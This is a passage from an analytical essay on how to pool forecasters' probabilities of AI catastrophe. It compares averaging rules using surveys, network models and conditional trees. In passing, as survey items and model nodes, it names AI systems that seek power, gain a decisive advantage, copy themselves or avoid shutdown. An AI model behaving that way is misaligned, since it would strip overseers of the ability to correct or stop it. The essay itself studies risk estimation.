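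Ord had raised similar objections in reply to Sevilla. In one example, we choose between a certain prize worth 10 and a gamble that pays 500 with an unknown probability. One expert puts that probability at 10% and another at 0.1%. The gamble is worth about 25 under the arithmetic mean and about 5 under the geometric mean of odds, so the choice depends on the pooling rule. Ord then lowered the second expert's figure to 0.0000001%. The arithmetic mean hardly changes, but under the geometric mean of odds, even a gamble that pays 500,000 is worth only about 5. If the second expert says zero, the geometric mean is also zero, and no prize is large enough to justify the gamble. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls this the "veto effect".

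Some readers found such pairs of experts unrealistic. They argued that if two calibrated people disagree by a factor of 100 million, one of them has probably seen decisive evidence, and we should listen to whoever will bet heavily at those odds. Ord answered that scientists do give probabilities like these, because they report a model's result, such as one in a trillion, without allowing for the chance that the model is wrong.

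The arithmetic mean has the opposite problem, because a single high estimate can keep it high. If one forecaster in ten says 50%, the pooled estimate is at least 5%, however good the other nine forecasters' reasons for giving low numbers are. Either method can give one forecaster a lot of influence, so the choice depends partly on whether we are more worried about careless low estimates or careless high ones.

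Ord thought the arithmetic mean could also be wrong. Suppose two experts put an institution's annual chance of failure at 10% and 0.1%, and we want its expected lifespan. The arithmetic mean of the probabilities implies about 20 years, and the geometric mean of odds implies about 100. But if one expert is right and we don't know which, the expected lifespan is the average of 10 years and 1,000 years, or 505. Each year the institution survives is evidence for the more optimistic expert, and a single pooled annual probability can't reflect that.

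In another of Ord's examples, every kind of average gives the wrong answer. Someone deals a jack, a queen and a king to three players, one card each, and the king wins. Players A and B look at their own cards, and each privately tells us that C has a 50% chance of winning. Neither can be holding the king, since a player with the king would have said 0%. C must have it, so the right answer is 100%. Ord concluded that a list of probabilities isn't enough to determine the pooled figure, because we also need to know how the forecasters' evidence is related.

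Sevilla later argued that the card game is unusual because the forecasts become more informative when combined. Before anyone answers, C's chance is a third. One answer of 50% raises it to a half, and a second makes it certain. More often, each extra forecast adds less than the one before. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) studies this more common case and shows that extremizing can improve on plain averaging there when people estimate quantities.

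### Sevilla's exception

Sevilla accepted part of the criticism and published a revised guide. It keeps the geometric mean of odds as the default, but recommends the arithmetic mean for combining models that rest on mutually exclusive assumptions, where the law of total probability applies. For example, someone might estimate when transformative AI will arrive assuming it comes from today's methods, and again assuming it comes from emulating human brains. If the data contain badly calibrated outliers, the guide recommends removing them, or using the median if that isn't possible.

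The distinction is between a model, which assumes one picture of the world, and a considered opinion, which already allows for several. Tammet and colleagues make a similar distinction. They find that averaging probabilities is correct when one of several cases applies and we don't know which. The geometric mean of odds is correct under other conditions, such as when two forecasters start from a 50% base rate and have independent evidence, but each exaggerates it by doubling the log odds. Adding their log odds and halving the total to correct the exaggeration is the same as averaging the log odds, which gives the geometric mean of the odds.

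AI forecasters don't fit clearly on either side of this distinction. Another reader pointed out to Sevilla that people's judgements are models of a kind. Someone who gives 0.1% because they reject the idea of power-seeking AI is close to assuming one picture of the world, while someone who gives 5% after weighing the arguments for and against that idea has already done some averaging. A panel probably includes both kinds of forecaster.

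### The compromise proposed to Bates

The FTX Foundation employee agreed that the geometric mean of odds was a reasonable way to pool experts' estimates and objected only to using it for decisions. The proposed procedure was to pool the estimates of each premise this way, put a distribution of uncertainty around each pooled estimate, derive the distribution for the overall risk, and act on its arithmetic mean.

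How much taking the arithmetic mean at the end changes the answer depends on how wide the distributions are. In the employee's example, three experts give odds of 1 to 1,000, 1 to 100 and 1 to 10. The pooled estimate is 1 to 100, or about 1%, and the experts' spread corresponds to a standard deviation of a factor of 6.5 in either direction. The employee put the arithmetic mean of this distribution at about 1.4%. But if the distribution is a bell curve in log odds, its mean is nearly 4%. That is slightly higher than the 3.4% from averaging the three experts' probabilities directly, so taking the arithmetic mean undoes the effect of pooling by odds.

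The same thing happens with a chain of premises. If the uncertainty about each premise in Bates's survey is as wide as the respondents' disagreement, and independent across premises, the procedure gives a figure near 9.7%, the product of the arithmetic means. With no uncertainty, it gives 18.7%, the product of the premises pooled by odds. The compromise is a sensible way to separate what the experts collectively believe from what to do about it. But it gives no way to decide how much of their disagreement to count as our own uncertainty, and the result depends mostly on that.

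Bates saw no principled reason to prefer either average. Bates thought the choice depended on whether the simulation's results were still more like forecasts, which would favour averaging odds, or had become more like outcomes, which would favour averaging probabilities. Bates preferred to publish the whole distribution, but someone deciding whether to take a bet or how much to spend on prevention usually needs a single probability.

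### Opinions or worlds

Bates described the spread of artificial forecasters as a distribution over worlds we might live in, but summarised it by the geometric mean of odds, which conflicts with that description. According to the essay, there is a 7.6% chance that we live in a world where the risk is above 35%. Those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 35%, or about 2.7%, to the overall probability of catastrophe, which is more than the 1.6% given by the geometric mean of odds. If the artificial forecasters represent possible worlds, the overall risk has to be their arithmetic mean, 9.65%. The 1.6% figure may be a defensible summary if they represent opinions, but then we can't conclude that we probably live in a low-risk world.

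The "worlds" are better read as opinions, because their spread depends on who took part. If Bates had recruited another 42 people from a more sceptical forum, the share of low-risk "worlds" would have risen, even though nothing about AI would have changed.

A true 10% risk of catastrophe can be divided into possible worlds in many ways, such as equal chances of a 9.9% and a 10.1% risk, equal chances of a 1% and a 19% risk, or a 10% chance of a 99.1% risk and a 90% chance of a 0.1% risk. All three average to 10%, so a bet on catastrophe has the same value in each case. The cases differ in how much we could gain from research or prevention, but only if the division corresponds to something real.

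The employee gave an example of how this could mislead a funder. Suppose a quarter of respondents think safe AI will be easy to build and three quarters think it will be nearly impossible. A funder might conclude that the matter is already settled one way or the other, so safety work can achieve little. The survey would produce the same answers if respondents disagreed about who will build advanced AI. It might be easy for a well-funded laboratory to make it safe, and nearly impossible for a small group without a safety team. In that case, a funder could do a lot of good by influencing who builds it.

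### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

The gap between averages is just as clear when no probabilities are multiplied together. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023 who had recently published at leading AI venues. Each respondent who was asked about extinction received one of three questions about it.

| Probability that this causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Respondents | Median | Arithmetic mean |
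|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

On the first question, the mean of 16.2% is more than three times the median. The gap is too large to be sampling error, since the standard error of the mean is only about 0.6 percentage points. At least half the respondents gave 5% or less, so the half with the higher estimates must have averaged at least 27%.

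Both figures accurately summarize the same data, and people quote the survey using either one. The median researcher gives AI a 5% chance of causing such an outcome. The mean is 16.2%, which is the probability we would expect to get by adopting the view of a researcher picked at random. Grace and colleagues averaged the respondents' probability distributions to estimate when AI milestones would arrive, so the survey's best-known dates come from an arithmetic mean, while its best-known extinction figure is a median.

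The wording of the question also affected the result. Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could cause extinction, so the second question should have had lower answers, but its median was twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, so the gap doesn't show that any individual was inconsistent. Grace and colleagues treat framing effects elsewhere in the survey as evidence that even the pooled answers may not be accurate. Only 15% of the people they contacted took part. In this survey, though, choosing between the median and the mean changed the result more than choosing among the three questions.

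### Whether the tests carry over to AI catastrophe

In the debate over Bates's essay, one defender of the geometric mean of odds argued that it performs best on complex events, and that treating AI risk differently would require a clear reason. The same person would have pooled each respondent's own total, which gives 2.3%. It seems fair to ask for a clear reason, but there are several reasons to doubt that the tests are good evidence about AI catastrophe.

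The Metaculus comparison used forecasts between 1% and 99%, so it can show that a forecast of 2% should count for more alongside one of 40% than it does in the arithmetic mean, but not how to treat Thorstad's forecast of 0.00002%. In Sevilla's simulations, the two means typically differ by no more than 3 percentage points when individual forecasts lie between 10% and 90%, but the difference can reach 18 points when they lie between 0.7% and 99.2%.

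The Brier score is also poorly suited to testing small probabilities. If the true chance of an event is 0.01%, forecasting 1% instead worsens the score by about 0.0001 on average, a sixtieth of the gap between the scores of the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of odds on Metaculus. Log loss would detect the error more easily, but only with many resolved questions about events that rare, and those questions would have to resemble AI catastrophe closely enough for the same people to make the same kinds of mistakes.

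Very low answers may also arise for different reasons. Someone who gives one in a million on an ordinary question often knows something specific, such as that the deadline has already passed. Someone who gives each step in a six-premise chain 10% also arrives at one in a million, but may have no strong evidence about any of the steps. The geometric mean of odds treats the two answers alike.

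## Network models and conditional trees

A chain of premises describes one route to catastrophe and has no separate place for a factor that affects several steps at once. A network can include several routes as well as these shared factors. It consists of questions, called nodes, and arrows that show which answers affect the probabilities of others. Including more routes partly answers the objection that a chain counts only the disasters in which every premise holds. But a network needs many more probabilities than a chain, and somebody still has to pool the forecasters' estimates of them.

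### The Modeling Transformative AI Risk project

*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes a large network of this kind, which Bates expected to replace the figures in the essay. It extends an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah that mapped the main disagreements about AI risk. The network covers the arrival of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do almost all the economically useful information work that people do, and the ways it could end in disaster.

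In the model, misaligned HLMI requires that HLMI arrives, that people can't correct its course as they go, and that nobody has found a way to align it in advance. As an example with invented numbers, suppose these conditions have probabilities of 80%, 50% and 50%, each assuming the ones before it. Multiplying them gives a 20% chance of misaligned HLMI, which leaves a 60% chance of aligned HLMI.

The next question in the model is whether any group or AI system gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to neutralise all opposition. If misaligned HLMI gains this advantage, the outcome is treated as a catastrophe. Even if nobody gains it, humanity can lose control gradually, as many systems pursue imperfect versions of what people want, or suddenly, when systems that society depends on fail together. Aligned HLMI can also lead to a bad outcome if the people directing it misuse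 a decisive advantage, or if competition between groups destroys most of what people value.

| Situation | Probability | Chance that it ends in catastrophe | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned HLMI, decisive advantage | 8% | 100% | 8% |
| Misaligned HLMI, no decisive advantage | 12% | 25% | 3% |
| Aligned HLMI, decisive advantage | 12% | 5% | 0.6% |
| Aligned HLMI, no decisive advantage | 48% | 2% | 1% |

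The four situations exclude one another, so we can add their contributions, which gives 12.6%. A chain that followed only the top row would give 8%. Routes within a single situation may overlap, and adding those would count some catastrophes twice. For two such routes, the rule is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

### What a network changes about pooling

In the project's model, faster AI progress makes misalignment more likely, because people have less time to fix mistakes. Faster progress also makes one group more likely to pull far ahead of everyone else. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely. With fast progress, the chance of misalignment is 40%, and the chance that a misaligned system then gains a decisive advantage is 70%. With slow progress, both chances are 10%. The probability of both events is 28% in the fast case and 1% in the slow case, or 14.5% on average. Averaging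 each step over the two cases before multiplying would give 25% × 40%, or 10%.

The same numbers could describe two experts, one certain that progress will be fast and the other certain that it will be slow. Pooling their answers to the two later questions and then multiplying gives 10%, while multiplying before pooling gives 14.5%. If the network includes a node for the speed of progress, and the experts agree about what would follow from each speed, pooling their answers at every node also gives 14.5%. The order stops mattering because the network now includes the source of their disagreement. This works only if its builders can identify that source and the experts disagree about little else.

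Pooling at each node has an advantage when the experts' disagreement is mostly error. The project's model estimates the arrival of HLMI by taking the earliest date at which any of several approaches succeeds. Suppose two approaches would both succeed in 2050, and an expert's estimate for each is equally likely to be ten years too early or ten years too late. The earlier of the two estimates is then 2040 three times out of four, and its average is 2045. Averaging many experts' dates for each approach before choosing the earliest would remove most of this five-year bias if the experts' errors are independent, whereas choosing each expert's earliest date and then averaging would leave all of it.

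The project's team recognised this bias and an opposite one. Each approach needs both hardware and software, so its date is the later of two uncertain dates, which tends to be too late. The team left both biases uncorrected because they did not know which was larger.

### The plan for eliciting experts' views

The team planned to calculate the probabilities of catastrophe by Monte Carlo simulation, drawing values for the uncertain inputs many times and recording the results. The inputs could come from some of the experts or from a weighted average of them all. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, a forum post by the project, argues that averaging the experts' answers at each node and running the simulation would not be enough, because experts disagree about which questions make sense as well as about the answers. If two people mean different things by HLMI, for example, the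 average of their dates doesn't estimate when either thing will arrive.

The team therefore wanted to start with pile sorting, a method from anthropology. An expert receives cards with terms from the AI safety debate, groups them in whatever way seems useful, and explains the groups to an interviewer. Comparing the results should show where experts have different concepts. When the team wrote the post, they had tested the method only among themselves and had not worked out how to summarise its results without long discussion.

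They also planned to include what they called meta-uncertainties, such as the unreliability of long-term forecasts and the chance that the model itself is wrong, which would lower confidence in its results. Giving the model's estimate less weight means giving more to some fallback estimate, and their plan didn't include a value for it. If the invented 12.6% and a fallback of 1% each get half the weight, the combined estimate is 6.8%. With a fallback of 50%, it is 31%.

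The number of probabilities needed was another obstacle. In a standard Bayesian network, which stores a probability for every combination of answers, a yes-or-no question that depends on five others requires 32 conditional probabilities from each expert. Carlsmith's whole chain requires six. In the forum thread *Who is working on structured crowd forecasting*, a member of the project gave this as one reason for using more flexible software, which can connect nodes by formulas. The software can also hold separate values for different viewpoints, so the team could have run the whole model once for each expert and pooled the results. Comparing that result with the one from pooling at each node would have shown how much the order of pooling and running the model mattered.

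The project seems never to have published probabilities from outside experts or a pooled probability of catastrophe. The summary report describes software that "can incorporate" such estimates, and the forum posts describe collecting them as a later stage. So nobody knows whether the network would have produced a higher or lower probability of catastrophe than a chain, or how much the pooling method would have changed it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop on the subject, still describes most work on catastrophic AI risk as primarily qualitative.

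### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute used much smaller networks, called conditional trees, and did collect numbers for them. It wanted to find out which nearer-term events would most change people's estimates of the risk. Each node in a conditional tree is an event that may happen by some date, and the tree ends with the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100.

McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees gave their probability of extinction, then suggested events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would substantially change that probability. They usually did this for three successive dates, such as 2030, 2050 and 2070. The researchers offered $1,000 to anyone whose suggestion led to one of the most valuable questions. They found the experts through referrals. These experts were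 much more worried than those in the institute's earlier tournament, and 13 of the 21 put the risk of extinction above 10%.

The researchers turned the suggestions into 75 precisely worded questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each. The researchers then chose a short list using these answers and rankings by colleagues who knew the worried experts' views well. The superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question, and eleven worried experts each answered a few of the same questions.

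### How informative a question is

A question is informative if its answer is likely to change the forecaster's mind a lot. Let p be the forecaster's current probability of extinction, r the probability that the event happens, and q₁ the probability of extinction if it does. The probability of extinction if the event does not happen follows from these three:

q₀ = (p − r × q₁) / (1 − r).

The size of a change from p to q is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

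D(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The value of information is the average size of the change, weighted by how likely each answer is:

V = r × D(q₁, p) + (1 − r) × D(q₀, p).

McCaslin and colleagues divide V by the most it could possibly be, which is the value of learning for certain whether extinction will happen:

H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

For example, one superforecaster gave a 0.5% probability that, by 2030, AI systems would be preventing many people from using their money, voting, moving freely or getting access to the internet, housing or jobs. The forecaster put the probability of extinction at 0.1%, but said that this event would raise it to 10%. The probability of both is therefore 0.5% × 10%, or 0.05%, which is half the forecaster's total extinction risk. If the event does not happen, the probability of extinction falls to about 0.05%.

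The change from 0.1% to 10% has a size of 0.367, and the change from 0.1% to 0.05% has a size of 0.00015. Weighting these by the probabilities of the two answers, 0.5% and 99.5%, gives a V of 0.00198, which is 25% of the maximum, H, of 0.00791. More than 90% of V comes from the answer to which the forecaster gave a 0.5% chance. A question with two equally likely answers that would move the same forecaster only to 0.09% or 0.11% has less than 0.1% of the maximum value.

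### Whether the ranking depended on pooling

McCaslin and colleagues calculated this percentage for each forecaster and took the arithmetic mean. They also reported a z-score and a pairwise measure. The z-score measures how far a question scored above or below a forecaster's own average, so people who gave high values to everything do not dominate. The pairwise measure is how often a question scored higher than the others for similar dates when the researchers repeatedly resampled the answers. The table gives the superforecasters' results for six of the questions.

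| Event | Mean percentage of maximum | Mean z-score | Pairwise wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030, AI restricts many people's money, votes or movement | 3.55% | 0.13 | 83% |
| By 2030, deep-learning revenue has kept doubling every two years | 1.68% | −0.04 | 59% |
| By 2030, experts think extinction-level pathogens will soon be feasible | 1.37% | 0.57 | 75% |
| By 2050, AI kills over a million people and the response is ineffective | 6.34% | 0.08 | 67% |
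| By 2050, developers shut down a costly AI that has sought power | 1.59% | 0.53 | 87% |
| By 2070, AI investment is high and signs for safety are poor | 0.54% | 0.67 | 64% |

The ranking depends on the measure. For events after 2030, a different question ranks first on each of the three measures. For events by 2030, the restrictions question ranks first on the mean and on pairwise wins, but the pathogen question has the highest z-score.

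The forecaster in the worked example accounts for most of the restrictions question's mean. If that person were left out of both questions, the mean for the restrictions question would be about 0.5%, well below the pathogen question's, which would stay at about 1.4%. In the earlier one-minute survey, the same person gave the restrictions question only 1.8% of the maximum and the pathogen question 43%, although the researchers changed the pathogen question's wording between the surveys.

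McCaslin and colleagues defend the arithmetic mean by arguing that one unusual answer in a small group may represent a real faction in a larger population. That is possible, but an answer that changes so much within two months is weak evidence of a settled view. No two questions' means differed statistically significantly after correction for multiple comparisons, so none of the rankings is secure.

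The rankings based on the worried experts' answers were somewhat more stable across the three measures. The restrictions question ranked first among the 2030 questions on all three. Among the questions about later dates, one about whether aligned AGI would exist by 2070 ranked first on the mean and pairwise wins, while the one about shutting down a power-seeking AI ranked narrowly first on the z-score.

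The project's main result is that, on average, the superforecasters found the interview questions for 2030 nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting websites. This result does not depend on the exact order of the questions. If the restrictions question scored 0.5% instead of 3.55%, the average for the interview questions would fall from 1.2% to 0.8%, still well above the 0.28% of the best website question.

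The researchers were right to calculate the value for each person before averaging, because averages can conflict even if every forecaster is consistent, as with the medians of Good Judgment's panel. On average, the superforecasters gave the restrictions event a 16% chance, said it would multiply the risk of extinction by 13.4, and put the total risk of extinction at 0.25%. Treating these averages as one person's answers gives a 3.35% risk of extinction if the event happens, and so a 0.54% chance that both happen. This is impossible, because it is more than twice the total risk of extinction.

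### A tree with its own total

Seven of the superforecasters also considered four events together: the restrictions, the pathogens, the million deaths and the power-seeking AI. Four yes-or-no events have 16 possible combinations. For each, the forecasters gave the probability that it would occur and the probability of extinction if it did. McCaslin and colleagues averaged the two sets of probabilities separately, then multiplied and added them. This is pool-then-multiply, with a sum over 16 branches:

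P(extinction) = Σ mean P(combination) × mean P(extinction | combination).

The result was 0.94%, nearly four times the 0.25% that the group had averaged in July 2023. Part of the rise came from two forecasters who had raised their estimates by the time of the new survey in early 2024, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. The other five had not changed theirs.

These changes seem too small to explain the whole increase. The original eight estimates averaged 0.25%, so they totaled 2 percentage points, and the seven people in the new survey accounted for at most that much. The two increases add 3.5 points, so the new average of the seven people's own estimates is at most 5.5/7, or about 0.8%.

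The rest of the 0.94% probably comes from averaging the two sets of probabilities separately. With arithmetic means, pooling first gives a higher total when the people who consider a combination likely tend to consider it less dangerous. This was the case for the restrictions question, where the forecaster who thought the event would multiply the risk by 100 gave it a 0.5% chance, while the others gave it 18% on average and thought it would hardly change the risk. Carlsmith's written reviewers had the opposite pattern, and pooling first lowered their arithmetic mean.

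The forecasters found conditional questions difficult. Many initially gave answers that implied the event and extinction together were more likely than extinction alone, and the survey prompted them to revise. The questions for 2030 will allow a better test, because the institute can then ask the same people for new estimates and compare these with the estimates they had predicted they would give.

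### Two camps and one average

Before rating the questions, the eight superforecasters had debated at length with people who were far more worried about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute ran this adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023 and published the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts, whom it found through its funder Open Philanthropy and the effective altruism community. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

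The table gives each group's median. Its last two columns are new calculations, which combine the two medians with equal weight.

| Forecast | Sceptics | Concerned | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% | 12.6% | 1.8% |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
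| AI that outperforms people at most economically relevant thinking arrives by 2100 | 90% | 88% | 89.0% | 89.0% |
| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 35.0% | 34.8% |

For catastrophe by 2100, the arithmetic mean is about six times the geometric mean of odds, and neither is close to what either group believes. The median of all 22 estimates would be no better. If every concerned participant gave a higher estimate than every sceptic, the median would be halfway between the highest sceptic estimate and the lowest concerned estimate, so the two least typical people would determine it. The groups also get equal weight because the institute chose groups of equal size to study their disagreement.

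The choice of average makes almost no difference to the estimate for severe harm over 1,000 years. Severe harm here includes major falls in population and very low well-being as well as extinction. The groups largely agree that AI may eventually do great damage but disagree about when. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force that determines the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. A pooled 10% for 2100 shows neither the long-run agreement nor the disagreement about timing.

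An average also doesn't show what would change people's minds. The most informative questions for the concerned group were mostly about alignment research, while those for the sceptics were mostly about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful power-seeking. One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether evaluators would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. But judging by participants' answers, learning the outcome would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

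News can change the average estimate of catastrophe even if no forecaster changes their own. Suppose the sceptics give some event a 10% chance, the concerned group gives it 50%, and neither group's estimate of catastrophe depends on whether it happens. If the groups start with equal weights and the event happens, the concerned group should then get five times the sceptics' weight, which raises the arithmetic mean from 10.1% to 16.7%. If the event does not happen, the mean falls to 7.2%. Someone who knew only the pooled 10.1% could not calculate either figure.

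The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, which suggests they were not simply misunderstanding one another. Many of those who changed their estimates did not attribute the change to the debate. The institute traced much of the disagreement to broader views about the world. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones. The disagreement therefore looks more like two competing views than random error around a shared one. If a decision needs a single probability, this favours a weighted arithmetic mean of the two groups' overall estimates, though it does not determine the weights.

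Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary discussed why the concerned group had placed more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments, which is relevant to those weights. One commenter suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history has to argue for it at length, while a sceptic can point to the historical record. Another replied that this was probably the explanation, but that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that this one's failure to persuade people with a good forecasting record is a strong sign that it is wrong too. The reply is right that explaining why the concerned group relies on such arguments does not make the arguments more reliable.

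### Layers of protection

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's *AI Survival Stories* builds its estimate from the ways humanity could survive. It describes four layers of protection. Technical barriers may stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or people may ban the research. If powerful AI arrives anyway, its goals may not lead it to destroy humanity, or people may reliably detect and disable the systems whose goals would. Catastrophe requires every layer to fail:

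P(catastrophe) = P(no barrier) × P(no ban | no barrier) × P(no alignment | neither) × P(no oversight | none of the three).

If each layer has a 50% chance of failing, assuming that the earlier ones have failed, the result is 6.25%.

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, accepts the formula but disputes which probabilities someone with no opinion should put into it. The best way to oversee powerful AI may be to use other AI, which works only if that AI is aligned. Grossi therefore splits oversight into methods that need aligned AI and methods that don't, and assigns each a 25% chance of success. If alignment fails, only the second kind can work, so the chance that oversight fails rises from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 9.4%. (Grossi calls this an increase of roughly 33%, but it is 50%.) Splitting off a third kind of oversight, which depends on a successful ban, raises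 the chance of catastrophe to 10.4%.

This argument also depends on the second kind of oversight being no more likely to succeed when alignment has failed than when it has not. But Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne define oversight as something that happens only if alignment fails. On that definition, if a method has a 25% chance of success before we know whether alignment has failed, it has a 50% chance once we know that alignment has failed, and the result is 6.25% again. Grossi is still right that if one layer's failure makes the next more likely to fail, a forecaster who gives every layer a middling probability will underestimate the risk.

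Unknown layers would instead lower the estimate. A fifth layer for survival stories that nobody has thought of, also with a 50% chance of failing, would halve the 6.25% to 3.1%. Four such extra layers would reduce it to 0.4%. Grossi concludes that there is no sensible basis for choosing a number here, so any estimate of catastrophe depends on an assumption about these layers.

Because this model's formula is still a product, a panel that used it would face the same choice as Carlsmith's reviewers about whether to combine estimates before or after multiplying. Asking about survival instead would not avoid the choice, since each forecaster's estimate for survival is 100% minus their estimate for catastrophe.

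Forecasters may also imagine different histories leading to the same layer's failure. Grossi describes a case in which people try to ban advanced AI, research loses funding, and a powerful system emerges anyway. Oversight is then harder because the methods for controlling AI have not kept up. Suppose one forecaster imagines this history and gives oversight an 80% chance of failing, while another imagines that nobody tried a ban and gives it 50%. Their average of 65% describes neither history. A network could add a node for whether anyone attempts a ban, but every forecaster would have to estimate oversight's chance of failing both with and without one.
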